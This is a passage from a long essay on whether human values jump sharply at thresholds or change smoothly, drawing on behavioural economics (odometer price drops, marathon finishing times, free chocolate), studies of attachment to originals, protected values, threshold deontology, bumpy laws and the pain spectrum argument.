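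Tversky and Kahneman's data can't support a claim about very small gains, because the smallest prize in their gambles was $50. Replacing their curve with a straight line between $0 and $1 would not change its predictions about choices that involve only zero and gains of $1 or more. Even below a dollar, the two curves never differ by more than 0.05, on a scale where $50 has a value of 31. Yet the new curve is Lipschitz for gains, with L = 1. The original curve's infinite slope at zero comes from using a power function, which is convenient and fits well over tens and hundreds of dollars.

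An experiment on tiny gains would be hard to interpret. Choosing between a hundredth and a fiftieth of a cent would take more effort than either amount is worth, so people might answer at random or just pick the larger number.

### The 80,000th mile

The data on used cars are much finer. *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market* (Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor, 2011) analysed more than 22 million sales at wholesale auctions, where dealers buy their stock. Cars with 79,800 to 79,899 miles on the odometer sold for about $10 more than cars with 79,900 to 79,999, which sold for about $210 more than cars with 80,000 to 80,100. Similar drops, mostly between $150 and $200, appeared at every 10,000-mile mark up to 100,000, with smaller ones at the 1,000-mile marks.

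The price drops remained when Lacetera and colleagues compared cars of the same make, model, year and body style from the same seller. This comparison matters because sellers hurried to auction cars before they crossed a mileage mark, so the cars on either side might have differed. Warranty terms and odometer tampering didn't explain the drops either. The most telling check came from Canada, where odometers count kilometres and prices dropped at multiples of 10,000 kilometres, not 10,000 miles. Engines wear the same over a given distance in both countries, so the drops depend on the digits the odometer shows.

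Lacetera and colleagues explain this with a model of limited attention. A buyer takes in the first digit of the mileage fully but discounts the rest by a fraction θ, which they estimate at 0.31. A car with 79,999 miles then registers as

70,000 + (1 − 0.31)·9,999 ≈ 76,900 miles,

while a car with 80,000 registers as 80,000. One more mile on the road adds about 3,100 miles in the buyer's mind. The model also implies that cars that lose value faster should have larger drops, and Hummers did have larger drops than Honda Accords. In a separate test, students who had just chosen between two cars could recall the first digit of the mileage over 90% of the time, the second just over half the time, and the later ones less than 15% of the time.

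In this model the buyer's valuation is linear in perceived mileage, so all of the jump comes from perception. Measuring distance in perceived miles would restore a Lipschitz bound. The recall test and the Canadian prices provide evidence for this distance that doesn't come from the American prices used to estimate θ, so it isn't circular in the way that defining distance by value would be. Hardly any buyer who thought about it would pay $200 to avoid a single mile, especially as the car will soon pass the mark anyway.

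Dealers, though, have a real reason to care about the 10,000-mile marks. *Estimating the Effect of Salience in Wholesale and Retail Car Markets* (Busse, Lacetera and colleagues, 2013) found that retail prices also drop there, and the auction data suggest that the inattention comes more from final customers than from dealers. A dealer who knows that customers will pay less for a car with 80,000 miles is right to bid less for it. So the same $200 drop can reflect one person's inattention and another's accurate forecast, and we can't separate the two using the auction price alone.

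### Four hours and one second

Marathon runners can hardly overlook their finishing times, but those times also cluster just below round numbers. Allen and colleagues collected about 9.5 million finishing times and found that 92,970 runners finished in the last minute before the four-hour mark, 30% more than the 71,682 who finished in the minute after it. At three hours, the difference was 51%.

Marathon runners push themselves physically to finish under round-number times such as four hours. Over the last 2.195 kilometres, runners on course for 3:55 to 4:02 slowed by 6–8% relative to their earlier pace, compared with about 8–11% for those on course for times further from four hours. About 35% of runners on course for a round-number time sped up, compared with about a quarter of other runners.

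Boston Marathon qualifying times explain little of the clustering. The race admits most runners only if they have beaten a qualifying time elsewhere, but three hours hasn't been a qualifying time since 1989, and leaving out runners for whom a round number was a qualifying time barely changed the results. Professional pacemakers don't explain the clustering either, since it also appeared in 3,268 races with fewer than 200 finishers. Inattention to later digits fits poorly because it predicts as much clustering at 3:20 as at 3:30, but the excess was 9% at 3:20 and 22% at 3:30.

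The remaining explanation is that runners care about reaching a goal, although some may care partly because they want to impress others. In one survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 86% of runners had a target time, and about half of the targets were multiples of 30 minutes. Runners can also change targets during a race. In the heat of the 2007 Chicago Marathon, nearly 99% slowed in the second half and few could have met their original goals, but finishing times still clustered at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. So a description of the world that includes a runner's time but not her current goal leaves out something she cares about.

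The clustering doesn't prove that value jumps at the goal, because a change in slope can also produce it. Suppose a runner has the kinked curve with an exponent of 1, so each second she saves is worth 2.25 points until she reaches her goal and 1 point after that. If saving another second takes 1.5 points of effort, she will speed up until she is on pace for her goal, but no further. Every runner for whom that second takes between 1 and 2.25 points of effort at the goal will finish exactly there.

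A jump at four hours gives an extra reward for finishing under that time, so it motivates only runners who can do so. It should draw them away from the times just after four hours, so we might expect a gap there. The counts for the first three minutes after the mark show no gap (71,682, 66,630 and 65,049), but runners who aim for 3:59 and misjudge their pace would fill it. Allen and colleagues simulated both shapes and found that either can produce the overall pattern.

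Allen and colleagues' best-fitting curve without a jump is so steep at the goal that it nearly has one. Around four hours, its exponent is 0.15 instead of 0.88, so finishing one second ahead of the goal is worth 54% as much as finishing a minute ahead. With an exponent of 0.88, it would be worth less than 3% as much. This estimate assumes that runners know exactly how fast they can go, and Allen and colleagues note that caution about missing the goal could produce the same spread of times. Another survey they cite gives more direct evidence because it asked runners how satisfied they were. Satisfaction fell faster below the goal than it rose above it, and it also jumped at the goal. Many runners would still endorse the goal after thinking about it, so the jump shouldn't be treated as an error in arithmetic.

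### Free chocolate and sure money

People's choices can jump when a price falls to zero. Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a choice of chocolates in experiments reported in *Zero as a Special Price* (2007). In the version that Ariely later made famous, a Lindt truffle cost 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss cost 1 cent, and 73% of customers chose the truffle. When both prices fell by a cent, the truffle still cost 14 cents more than the Kiss, but the Kiss was now free, and only 31% chose the truffle.

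On the Bradley–Terry scale, the Kiss gained 1.8 units on the truffle. A cent off each price can't produce that shift unless a single cent is worth at least 1.8 units. If every cent mattered so much, raising the truffle's price from 15 cents to 17 would cut its share from 73% to 7%, which is hard to believe. So the steepness is confined to the neighbourhood of zero. (These figures are rough, since they pool many customers.)

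One real benefit of a price of zero is that nobody has to look for a coin. To remove that benefit, Shampanier and colleagues sold chocolates at a cafeteria till, where customers were already paying for lunch, and the effect persisted. They attribute it to the pleasure of a free offer. The effect faded when people had to compare the options deliberately before choosing, which suggests that many customers wouldn't endorse the jump on reflection.

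Probability also has a special point, at certainty. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four out of five took the certain amount. When both probabilities were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, only 35% preferred the smaller prize. If people maximise expected utility, no utility function for money can explain both majorities. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first majority's choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), which is the opposite of what the second majority's choice requires.

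This is the certainty effect, in which reducing a probability from 100% to 80% matters more to people than reducing it from 25% to 20%. A sure payment can have practical advantages, since the recipient can commit the money today, but these prizes were hypothetical and nobody had plans to make. The pattern seems to come from how people weigh probabilities, and explaining it doesn't require a jump in how they value money.

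Nor does the experiment show a jump at certainty, because it skips from 100% straight to 80%. The 1979 theory allowed for a sudden drop in weight just below certainty. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced it with a continuous curve, which gives a probability p of winning the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

A 99.9% chance then gets a weight of 0.977 and a 99% chance gets 0.912. The first tenth of a percentage point of risk therefore lowers the prize's value by 2.3%, and the first full point lowers it by 8.8%. The loss over that first tenth is equivalent to 23% per point, and the rate keeps growing as the risk shrinks. Like the curve for small gains, this one is continuous but has no Lipschitz bound, and we can't infer how people value a 99.99% chance from choices between 80% and 100% chances.

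### Jump or steep slope?

Suppose the price of a car falls by $200 near 80,000 miles, and ignore ordinary depreciation. An analyst compares the average price in a band just below 80,000 miles with the average in an equally wide band just above it. If the whole fall happens at 80,000 miles, the estimated slope is $2 per mile with 100-mile bands, $20 with 10-mile bands and $200 with 1-mile bands. If the price instead falls steadily over 50 miles, the estimate never rises above $4 per mile, however narrow the bands. An analyst who used only 100-mile bands would get nearly the same estimate in both cases.

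Narrower bands contain fewer cars. Suppose the prices of otherwise similar cars typically vary by $2,000, and each 100-mile band holds 10,000 cars. The sampling error in the price difference is then about $28, so a $200 drop is easy to detect. A 1-mile band would hold 100 cars, and the error would be about $280, which is larger than the drop. The analyst could pool data from the marks at 10,000, 20,000 and so on, but only by assuming that prices change the same way at each.

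Even unlimited data couldn't rule out every Lipschitz constant L, because measurements come in discrete units. Odometers show whole miles and shops charge whole cents, so a $200 drop between 79,999 and 80,000 miles satisfies a Lipschitz bound with L = $200 per mile, just as the hospital's four-hour cutoff satisfied one with waits in whole minutes. Observations can only show that L must be at least a certain size.

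Underestimating L is easier than overestimating it and does more damage. The drops and the estimate of θ together imply that 10,000 miles reduce a car's value by roughly $500 to $650. An analyst who had seen prices only at 5,000 miles, 15,000 miles, 25,000 miles and so on would put L at about 6 cents per mile. In the 100-mile bands around 80,000 miles, the slope is at least $2.10 per mile, about 35 times as steep. Every limit calculated from the smaller figure would be wrong for cars near a 10,000-mile mark.

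Knowing where drops are likely solves most of this problem. Between one 10,000-mile mark and the next, the price falls by only about 4 cents per mile, apart from smaller drops at the 1,000-mile marks, so that slope and the ten drops at the 10,000-mile marks describe the price well. The council could likewise ask its resident about waits of 3 hours 55 minutes and 4 hours 5 minutes, rather than only about waits an hour apart. If it finds a drop, it can describe the same waits to other residents as 235 and 245 minutes. If the drop disappears, it was probably a reaction to the number four, but if it remains, it is more likely to reflect something that happens to patients.

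## Why can it matter which thing it is, or which line was crossed?

Suppose a town council wants to replace the old market hall with a copy that no test can distinguish from the original. Many residents would object, some strongly. By any physical measure, the town with the copy is as close as possible to the town with the original, so a large difference in value between them looks like the worst possible violation of a Lipschitz bound.

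It could be a real jump, where the residents' values change sharply between states that really are close. It could come from a useful rule, such as never trusting a developer who promises that the replacement will be just as good, though the values behind the rule might still be smooth. Or the council's description of the town may leave out a feature, such as who built the hall and what happened in it, so the two towns are further apart than the council thinks. We can sometimes tell which it is. If the missing feature comes in degrees, value should change gradually with it. If people are following a rule, they should relax it once they are sure its purpose doesn't apply. If the jump is real, it should remain even when the description includes any relevant features and people are sure they don't need the rule.

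### Blankets, goblets and paintings

The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children between three and six a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the duplicates. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that children accepted a replacement more readily for a toy that was merely a favourite.

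The children might simply have doubted that the copies were perfect. To see whether history mattered in itself, Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, so they trusted the machine to copy silver. But they thought the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy.

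Doubts about copying may still matter for a toy that seems half alive. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom told five- and six-year-olds that the machine had duplicated a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. So a child who suspects that her bear remembers her could refuse the copy because she thinks it lacks memories the bear has now.

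Adults value artworks in a similar way. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom gave people stories about originals and duplicates. Jarrett's *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012) describes one experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the paintings similar values. The rest read that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high, although both groups saw the same two pictures.

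How much the artist touched the work also mattered. In another experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor had worked by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, but this made far less difference for the furniture. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) reports that people thought a reproduction by the artist was worth substantially more than an authorised one by the artist's assistant. *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) found that physical contact also influenced how much people wanted celebrities' possessions, and that expected resale value explained only part of the appeal. This is some evidence for a missing feature, since contact comes in degrees and value seems to rise with it.

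People differ in how much weight they give an object's history. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person valued one original and its copy. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the object's estimated price, how much people wanted it, and whether they thought it belonged in a museum.

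| Object | Americans: original, copy | Gap | Indians: original, copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous artist's painting | 76, 39 | 37 | 70, 57 | 13 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79, 29 | 50 | 60, 49 | 11 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84, 44 | 40 | 73, 45 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 80, 49 | 31 | 76, 44 | 32 |

The gap of 11 could be chance, and Indians might care less about Kennedy. So Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 people and a sweater that had belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity. The Indian respondents now clearly preferred the original, but the gap was still larger among Americans for both the sweater and the painting. The two groups didn't differ reliably over the bone or the rock, so the difference seems specific to objects connected with particular people. The bone and the rock also show that an object's past can matter even if no famous person has touched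 it.

Some of this value may come from convention. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's norm of authenticity is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction its participants agree on. The norm helps people who sell things that are easy to copy, and a buyer who expects others to follow it has a reason to pay more for the original. It can't explain the value of the blankets, though, because nobody was going to resell them.

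### Why the present state isn't enough

If someone swaps the blanket on a child's bed with a perfect copy in the laboratory and leaves no trace, the arrangement of matter is exactly what it was before. If the child would still object to the swap, her value isn't a function of the present physical state, because a function gives the same state the same number. This is a bigger problem than the four-hour cutoff, which still had a utility function, though a discontinuous one.

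Philosophers reached a similar conclusion by thinking about love. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Christopher Grau imagines that a close friend is about to move to a planet exactly like Earth, where she will live as well as she would have here. An exact duplicate, with the same body and psychology, will take over her life on Earth. Nobody seems worse off, and you will never notice any difference, yet Grau expects most people to find the swap disturbing. He says a thing has "unique value" for someone who is reluctant to accept even an exact substitute for it. Unique value therefore differs from what G. E. Moore called intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's own nature and so is the same for exact duplicates.

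We can restore a utility function by describing the state as a pair (s, h), where s is the present arrangement and h records which object is which and how each came to be there. The child's two situations have the same s but different h, so they can have different values. This is allowed because world states can be whole histories, but we still have to choose how to measure the distance between two histories.

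The simplest choice is to put the original and any substitute a fixed distance D apart. On the table's scale, with L = 1, D must be at least 50 to fit the average American scores for the sweater, but only at least 11 to fit the Indian ones. Choosing D this way is circular, and it barely helps a learner predict new cases, because someone's attachment to her blanket is a poor guide to her attachment to her watch.

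A better distance would depend on which parts of the past matter to someone. Grau points out that a collector might exchange one of Jimi Hendrix's guitars for another, because both have the history the collector cares about. Someone who wanted the guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock would refuse. The kind of object matters too. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study in which 37 undergraduates read that somebody had duplicated an object and then destroyed the original. They were more likely to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if the object was a tool than if it was an artwork. They were also more likely to see a duplicate artwork this way if the original artist had made it.

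Derek Parfit thought that the distance between a person and her exact duplicate should be zero for anyone who loves her. *Love and History* (Grau 2010) describes his example, in which he falls in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make a Replica of herself. Parfit held that he ought to love the Replica, since she would have Mary's character and apparent memories of everything they did together. The same would not be true of Mary's identical twin, who would lack those memories. Grau replies that love can be a commitment to the person with whom one actually shared a past, and the Replica's history with Parfit is only simulated.

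Each side can accuse the other of choosing a convenient metric. Parfit can ask what good the real past does if the future will be exactly the same without it. Grau, drawing on the philosophers Kenneth Henley and Mark Johnston, answers that some concerns are basic. Nobody can give a further reason for wanting the world to go better either, and that doesn't make wanting it unreasonable. I find no decisive argument for either metric, but Grau's better describes what people care about in the swap.

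A missing feature therefore best explains most attachment to particular things and people. "Keep the original" is also a useful rule, since real copies are usually worse, but people resist the swap even in stories where the copy is perfect. None of these experiments showed a real jump, because that would require changing the history gradually, perhaps by replacing a blanket one thread at a time, and finding a thread at which its value collapsed.

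### Values people say they won't trade

Suppose a developer offers a town money for permission to fell an ancient wood, and a resident says no sum would be enough. The resident holds what Baron and Spranca call a protected value, one that people resist trading off against other values, especially economic ones. In *Protected Values* (1997), they suggest that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about consequences. If the rule forbids destroying ancient woodland, felling one acre breaks it just as felling a hundred does. So they expected people with protected values to be insensitive to quantity.

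Taken literally, this gives a utility that drops as soon as any woodland disappears and stays flat after that. If acres can be divided as finely as we like, utility is discontinuous at zero acres lost. If the resident wouldn't risk the wood for any sum of money, however small the risk, she violates the Archimedean axiom.

In practice, people are less absolute than this. They express protected values less strongly when a violation is smaller or less likely, which shouldn't happen if every violation were infinitely bad. When researchers asked people how they would resolve a conflict between two protected values, they resolved it much as they did other conflicts. They also tended to feel that such conflicts don't really occur, which makes it easier to call a value absolute.

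The evidence on quantity is also mixed. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to ignore how many harmful acts were involved. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) measured preferences in two ways. One measure reproduced the earlier insensitivity, but on the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than other people. So a flat response may reflect the questionnaire as much as the person, as it may have in the survey on saving birds.

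Philip Tetlock calls it a taboo trade-off when someone weighs a sacred value, such as a life, against a secular one, such as money. In an experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people judged a hospital administrator who could either save a boy who needed an expensive transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They disapproved of him if he thought about it for a long time, even if he eventually saved the boy. But when the choice was between two children's lives, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him if he took his time.

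The boy survives whether the administrator decides in a minute or a day. People seem to care about what the hesitation reveals about the administrator, which a description of the outcome leaves out. This is another missing feature, and it comes in degrees.

Wording can make people accept what they would otherwise refuse. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept exchanging a sacred value for a secular one when it is presented as a routine or tragic trade-off. If the council says that selling the wood will "raise revenue", residents may be furious, but if it says that the money will keep the stroke unit open, some of them may agree. Wording has less effect on protected values when the outcomes stay the same. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that describing options as gains or losses didn't affect people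 with strong protected values, but considerably changed the choices of those with few. The council's wording probably works differently because mentioning the stroke unit gives residents a new reason to agree.

Many protected values therefore look like useful rules. A resident who refuses to name a price is hard to bribe or wear down, and she saves herself a lot of deliberation. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make decisions easier for this reason, even when the decisions are upsetting. People also make exceptions when the stakes change, which fits a rule better than a real jump in how much they care. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who gives in may be failing to live up to a value she still thinks is absolute.

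### How many lives does it take?

In deontological ethics, some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people find this convincing when five lives are at stake, but fewer would insist on it if a million people would otherwise die. Threshold deontology is a compromise in which the constraint applies until enough is at stake, and beyond that point the consequences determine whether the act is right.

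The philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. If 1,000 lives justify a killing, why don't 999? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes the objection this way: thresholds are added to save the theory from counterexamples but have no connection with the rest of it. Hurd thinks the strength of the objection depends on a more basic question about deontology.

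Much depends on what happens to the constraint at the threshold. On one version, killing someone always counts as much as 1,000 deaths. On the other, the constraint is absolute below 1,000 lives and disappears at 1,000, so at 1,000 or more the killing counts as one death. Both versions forbid killing one person to save 999 and can allow it to save 1,001. But they treat one odd case very differently. In this case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* attributes to Alexander, 999 people are in danger and somebody drags in one more person to reach the threshold.

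| With 999 people in danger | Killing always counts as 1,000 deaths | Constraint vanishes at 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Let them die | −999 | −999 |
| Kill one person to save them | −1,000 | forbidden |
| Drag in one more, then kill one person to save all 1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |

If the constraint vanishes, endangering an extra person and then carrying out the killing is much better than doing nothing, even though the killing would otherwise be forbidden. If the constraint has a fixed weight, this plan is still worse than doing nothing, even before we count the wrong of endangering someone.

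The fixed weight involves no jump in value. Each extra life at stake changes the comparison by one life, and only the verdict switches, as when a shopper switches from tea to coffee because coffee has become cheaper. The number 1,000 may still be arbitrary, but a mistake about it does limited damage. If the right weight is 900, a person who uses 1,000 will refuse to kill when 950 lives are at stake, and lose the equivalent of 50 lives. If the constraint instead vanishes at 900, the same refusal loses the equivalent of 949. So arbitrariness is a much more serious objection to a real jump than to a heavy but finite weight.

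Some defenders of thresholds propose using ordinary moral intuitions to set them. This could produce a number, but people's intuitions might differ by a factor of a hundred, and averaging them wouldn't explain why one more life should matter so much.

Another explanation is that the constraint is a useful rule. Some consequentialists judge rules by their consequences, and judge acts only by whether they follow the best rules. A rule that let surgeons kill whenever their calculations favoured it would have bad consequences, because patients would avoid hospitals and surgeons would sometimes calculate badly. A reader commenting on the essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* adds that it may be easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people, as happens in the third row of the table. On this account, the constraint can be broken in extreme emergencies because the stakes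 then exceed the damage from breaking the rule, and that damage can vary smoothly.

Deontologists will reply that killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim, even when nobody else learns of it. They think a state is good or bad partly because of who caused a death, which a count of survivors leaves out. The essay challenges this reply by questioning whether their distinctions matter in the right way to the potential victims. Someone who will die either way may not care much whether the cause is a push or a failure to help.

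### The day before an eighteenth birthday

Since 2005, no American state has been able to execute a person for a murder committed the day before his eighteenth birthday, but some states can if he committed it a day later. The Supreme Court acknowledged when it drew this line that people do not suddenly mature at eighteen.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls such rules "bumpy" in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is smooth if a gradual change in its input, such as how much force a person used, leads to a gradual change in its output, such as the length of a prison sentence. It is bumpy if a gradual change in the input sometimes changes the output dramatically and sometimes doesn't change it at all. For example, a person who uses slightly too much force in self-defence can go to prison for years, while someone who uses slightly less goes free. Eisenberg agrees in *Discontinuities in Criminal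 Law* that criminal law is full of these jumps, even though punishment is supposed to fit the harm and the offender's culpability.

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth. If people deserve punishment in proportion to their wrongdoing, slightly more wrongdoing deserves slightly more punishment. The same is roughly true if punishment is meant to prevent harm. Bumpy laws therefore depart from the values that are supposed to justify them, so we shouldn't infer a jump in those values from a jump in the statutes.

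When punishment jumps at a line, a small mistake can do a lot of harm. Suppose a court scores force from 0 to 100, and anything up to 50 is reasonable. If the law imposes no punishment up to 50 and five years above it, a court that mistakes 50 for 51 wrongly imposes five years. If the sentence instead rises by a tenth of a year for each point above 50, the same mistake adds about five weeks. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), Kolber recommends smoothing the law partly because it makes errors in drawing the line less harmful.

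Bright lines let people know in advance where they stand and leave officials less room for favouritism. A person's age is easy to check, while a test of maturity would be costly and open to abuse. But predictability doesn't always require a bump. Kolber distinguishes whether a law is smooth or bumpy from whether it is a precise rule or a vague standard. A fine of $10 for every mile per hour over the limit is precise and smooth, whereas a "reasonable force" standard is vague and bumpy.

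Most legal lines, then, are better explained by the usefulness of having a rule than by a real jump in what matters at the line. But once a line exists, it gives people new reasons to care about it. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a customer one day too young may lose her licence, so she has good reason to care about that day, just as a car dealer does about the 80,000th mile. Some citizens also think that breaking a law is wrong in itself. A description that includes the customer's age but not the law leaves out something that matters to the shopkeeper and to these citizens.

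This makes it risky to learn values from verdicts alone. If the council asks only whether each level of soot is acceptable, a resident whose concern grows smoothly can give the same answers as one whose value drops sharply at 15 micrograms. To tell them apart, the council has to ask how much worse 16 is than 14, and whether each resident would still draw the line at 15 if she could set a charge that rose with every microgram.

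## Can a large moral difference be built from slight ones?

When the council asks a resident how much worse 16 micrograms of soot is than 14, it assumes that her judgments about small changes are consistent with her judgments about large ones. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes two examples about pain which suggest that people's judgments are not. The philosopher Stuart Rachels starts with pain A, a year of excruciating agony. Pain B is slightly less intense but lasts 100 years, and it seems worse than A. Ten thousand years of slightly milder pain, C, seems worse still. Continuing this way leads to pain Z, which is mild and lasts 10^50 years. Each pain seems worse than the one before, yet Rachels thinks A is worse than Z. Larry Temkin's version starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step and ends with a hangnail.

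If all these judgments are right, "worse than" is cyclic. No utility function could then represent how bad the pains are, because its values would have to rise at every step and still end lower than they started. A Lipschitz bound needs such a function, so it couldn't apply here.

### The pain spectrum argument

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the argument with three premises:

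- Finite Spectrum: a finite list of pain intensities leads from torture down to a hangnail, and each is only slightly lower than the one before.
- Tradeoffs: if one intensity is slightly lower than another, then for any number of years at the higher intensity, some larger number of years at the lower one is worse.
- Transitivity: whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C.

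Throughout, "slight" means a barely perceptible difference, no greater than the one between no pain and a hangnail. We also have to imagine that the lives contain nothing else that matters, so that boredom or a lost career can't influence the comparison.

The argument starts with two years of torture. Tradeoffs implies that some number of years of pain at the next lower intensity is worse, that some number of years at the intensity below that is worse still, and so on. The list of intensities is finite, so we eventually reach a hangnail. Transitivity then implies that enough years of hangnail pain are worse than two years of torture, a conclusion Pummer calls Hangnails for Torture.

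Some philosophers accept this conclusion because they distrust intuitions about very large numbers. If torture has intensity 100, a hangnail has intensity 1, and badness is intensity multiplied by years, then 201 years of hangnail pain are worse than two years of torture. Others doubt Tradeoffs. Temkin thinks there is strong reason to keep Tradeoffs and to reject the conclusion, and therefore strong reason to reject Transitivity. But he also sees strong reason to keep Transitivity, and doesn't say which we should give up.

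Pummer replies that giving up Transitivity wouldn't help, because a similar argument works without it. This argument compares every pain directly with the two years of torture. Three years of torture are clearly worse than two. According to a premise Pummer calls Tradeoffs*, whenever some duration at one intensity is worse than the two years of torture, some longer duration at the next intensity down is also worse than the two years of torture. Applying this premise repeatedly leads to the same conclusion about hangnails, without inferring that A is better than C from comparisons of A with B and B with C.

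Someone could accept Tradeoffs and reject Tradeoffs*, but Pummer finds this very implausible. Both seem true because we reject Hypersensitivity, the view that a slight difference in one respect, such as intensity, can outweigh any difference in another, such as duration. It would be odd if extra years could make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains with each other, but not when we compare each of them with the torture. Pummer concludes that the pain spectrum gives us at most a weak reason to reject Transitivity.

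One objection is that the link between Tradeoffs and Tradeoffs* seems plausible only to people who already believe in Transitivity. Pummer answers that the link covers only special cases, in which one pain is slightly milder and much longer than another, and that many people would find it plausible even if they doubted Transitivity in general.

Another objection relies on Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, which denies that betterness depends only on how much goodness each thing has in itself. If what matters about a pain can depend on what we compare it with, extra years might count in one comparison but not in another. Pummer replies that Temkin defends this view and still finds Transitivity plausible, since otherwise he would see no paradox, and that he should find the link plausible too. This is a good answer to Temkin, but someone fully committed to the Essentially Comparative View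 could reject both principles, though they would still have to explain why the extra years stop counting.

### Steps too small to notice

In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring notches, so each turn seems worth making. But at 1,000 the pain is so bad that she would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.

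In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that the turns can't all be painless. Suppose she repeatedly records how she feels at each notch. At notch 10 she might report no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time. If every notch produced the same mix as the one before, notch 1,000 would feel like notch 0. So the mix has to change somewhere, perhaps to 81% and 19% at notch 11. She might never detect this change by switching back and forth between the two notches, but she would still be accepting a slightly higher chance of discomfort at every moment of her life.

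In a revised version of the puzzle, she knows that a turn may make things slightly worse, but thinks $10,000 easily makes up for it. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this as similarity-based decision-making, where people ignore the respects in which two options are similar and decide on the rest. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer who ignores one-point differences in intelligence prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, because of their experience. But the difference in intelligence between the first and third is too big to ignore, and if intelligence then takes priority, the employer prefers the third to the first. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles like this in experiments, and participants who learned what they had done typically thought they had made a mistake.

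Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the woman instead work out how much money would be as good for her as moving from notch 0 to each of the other notches. This gives every notch a number, so her ranking can't contain a cycle. If notch 1,000 has a lower number than notch 0, the number must fall on at least one turn, and that turn isn't worth $10,000 to her.

The same habit might explain why Tradeoffs is so appealing. When one pain lasts a hundred times as long as another and is only slightly milder, it's easy to ignore the difference in intensity. This gives us some reason to distrust the judgments about neighbouring pains, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

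### Why continuity isn't enough

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003) argue in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* that the original argument needs more than the premise that for every pain, some milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. That premise doesn't guarantee that a sequence of ever milder pains will reach one as mild as a hangnail. If the drops in intensity keep shrinking, there can be infinitely many of them without the pain ever becoming mild. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, in which Achilles never seems to catch up because he always has some distance left to run. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, calls it a fallacy to assume that a quantity that keeps falling must eventually pass any lower level.

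A simple formula shows how the chain can break. Suppose the badness of t years of pain at intensity I is

I·t/(1 + t).

Pain is always worse if it is more intense or lasts longer. But as pain at intensity I lasts longer, its badness approaches I without reaching it. Two years of torture at intensity 100 score 66.7, while hangnail pain at intensity 1 scores less than 1 however long it lasts. The table shows how long a milder pain must last to be as bad as the two years of torture.

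| Intensity | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 5 |
| 70 | 20 |
| 67 | 200 |
| 66 | no number is enough |

A chain of ever-worse pains that starts with the two years of torture therefore breaks no later than intensity 66. It can break much sooner, because making one pain longer makes it harder for the next to be worse. Suppose we lower the intensity by one point and double the duration at each step, as Temkin does. After five steps we reach 64 years at intensity 95, which scores 93.5. The next pain, 128 years at intensity 94, scores only 93.3. It would be worse than the previous pain if it lasted 203 years, but then no pain at intensity 93, however long, would be worse than it.

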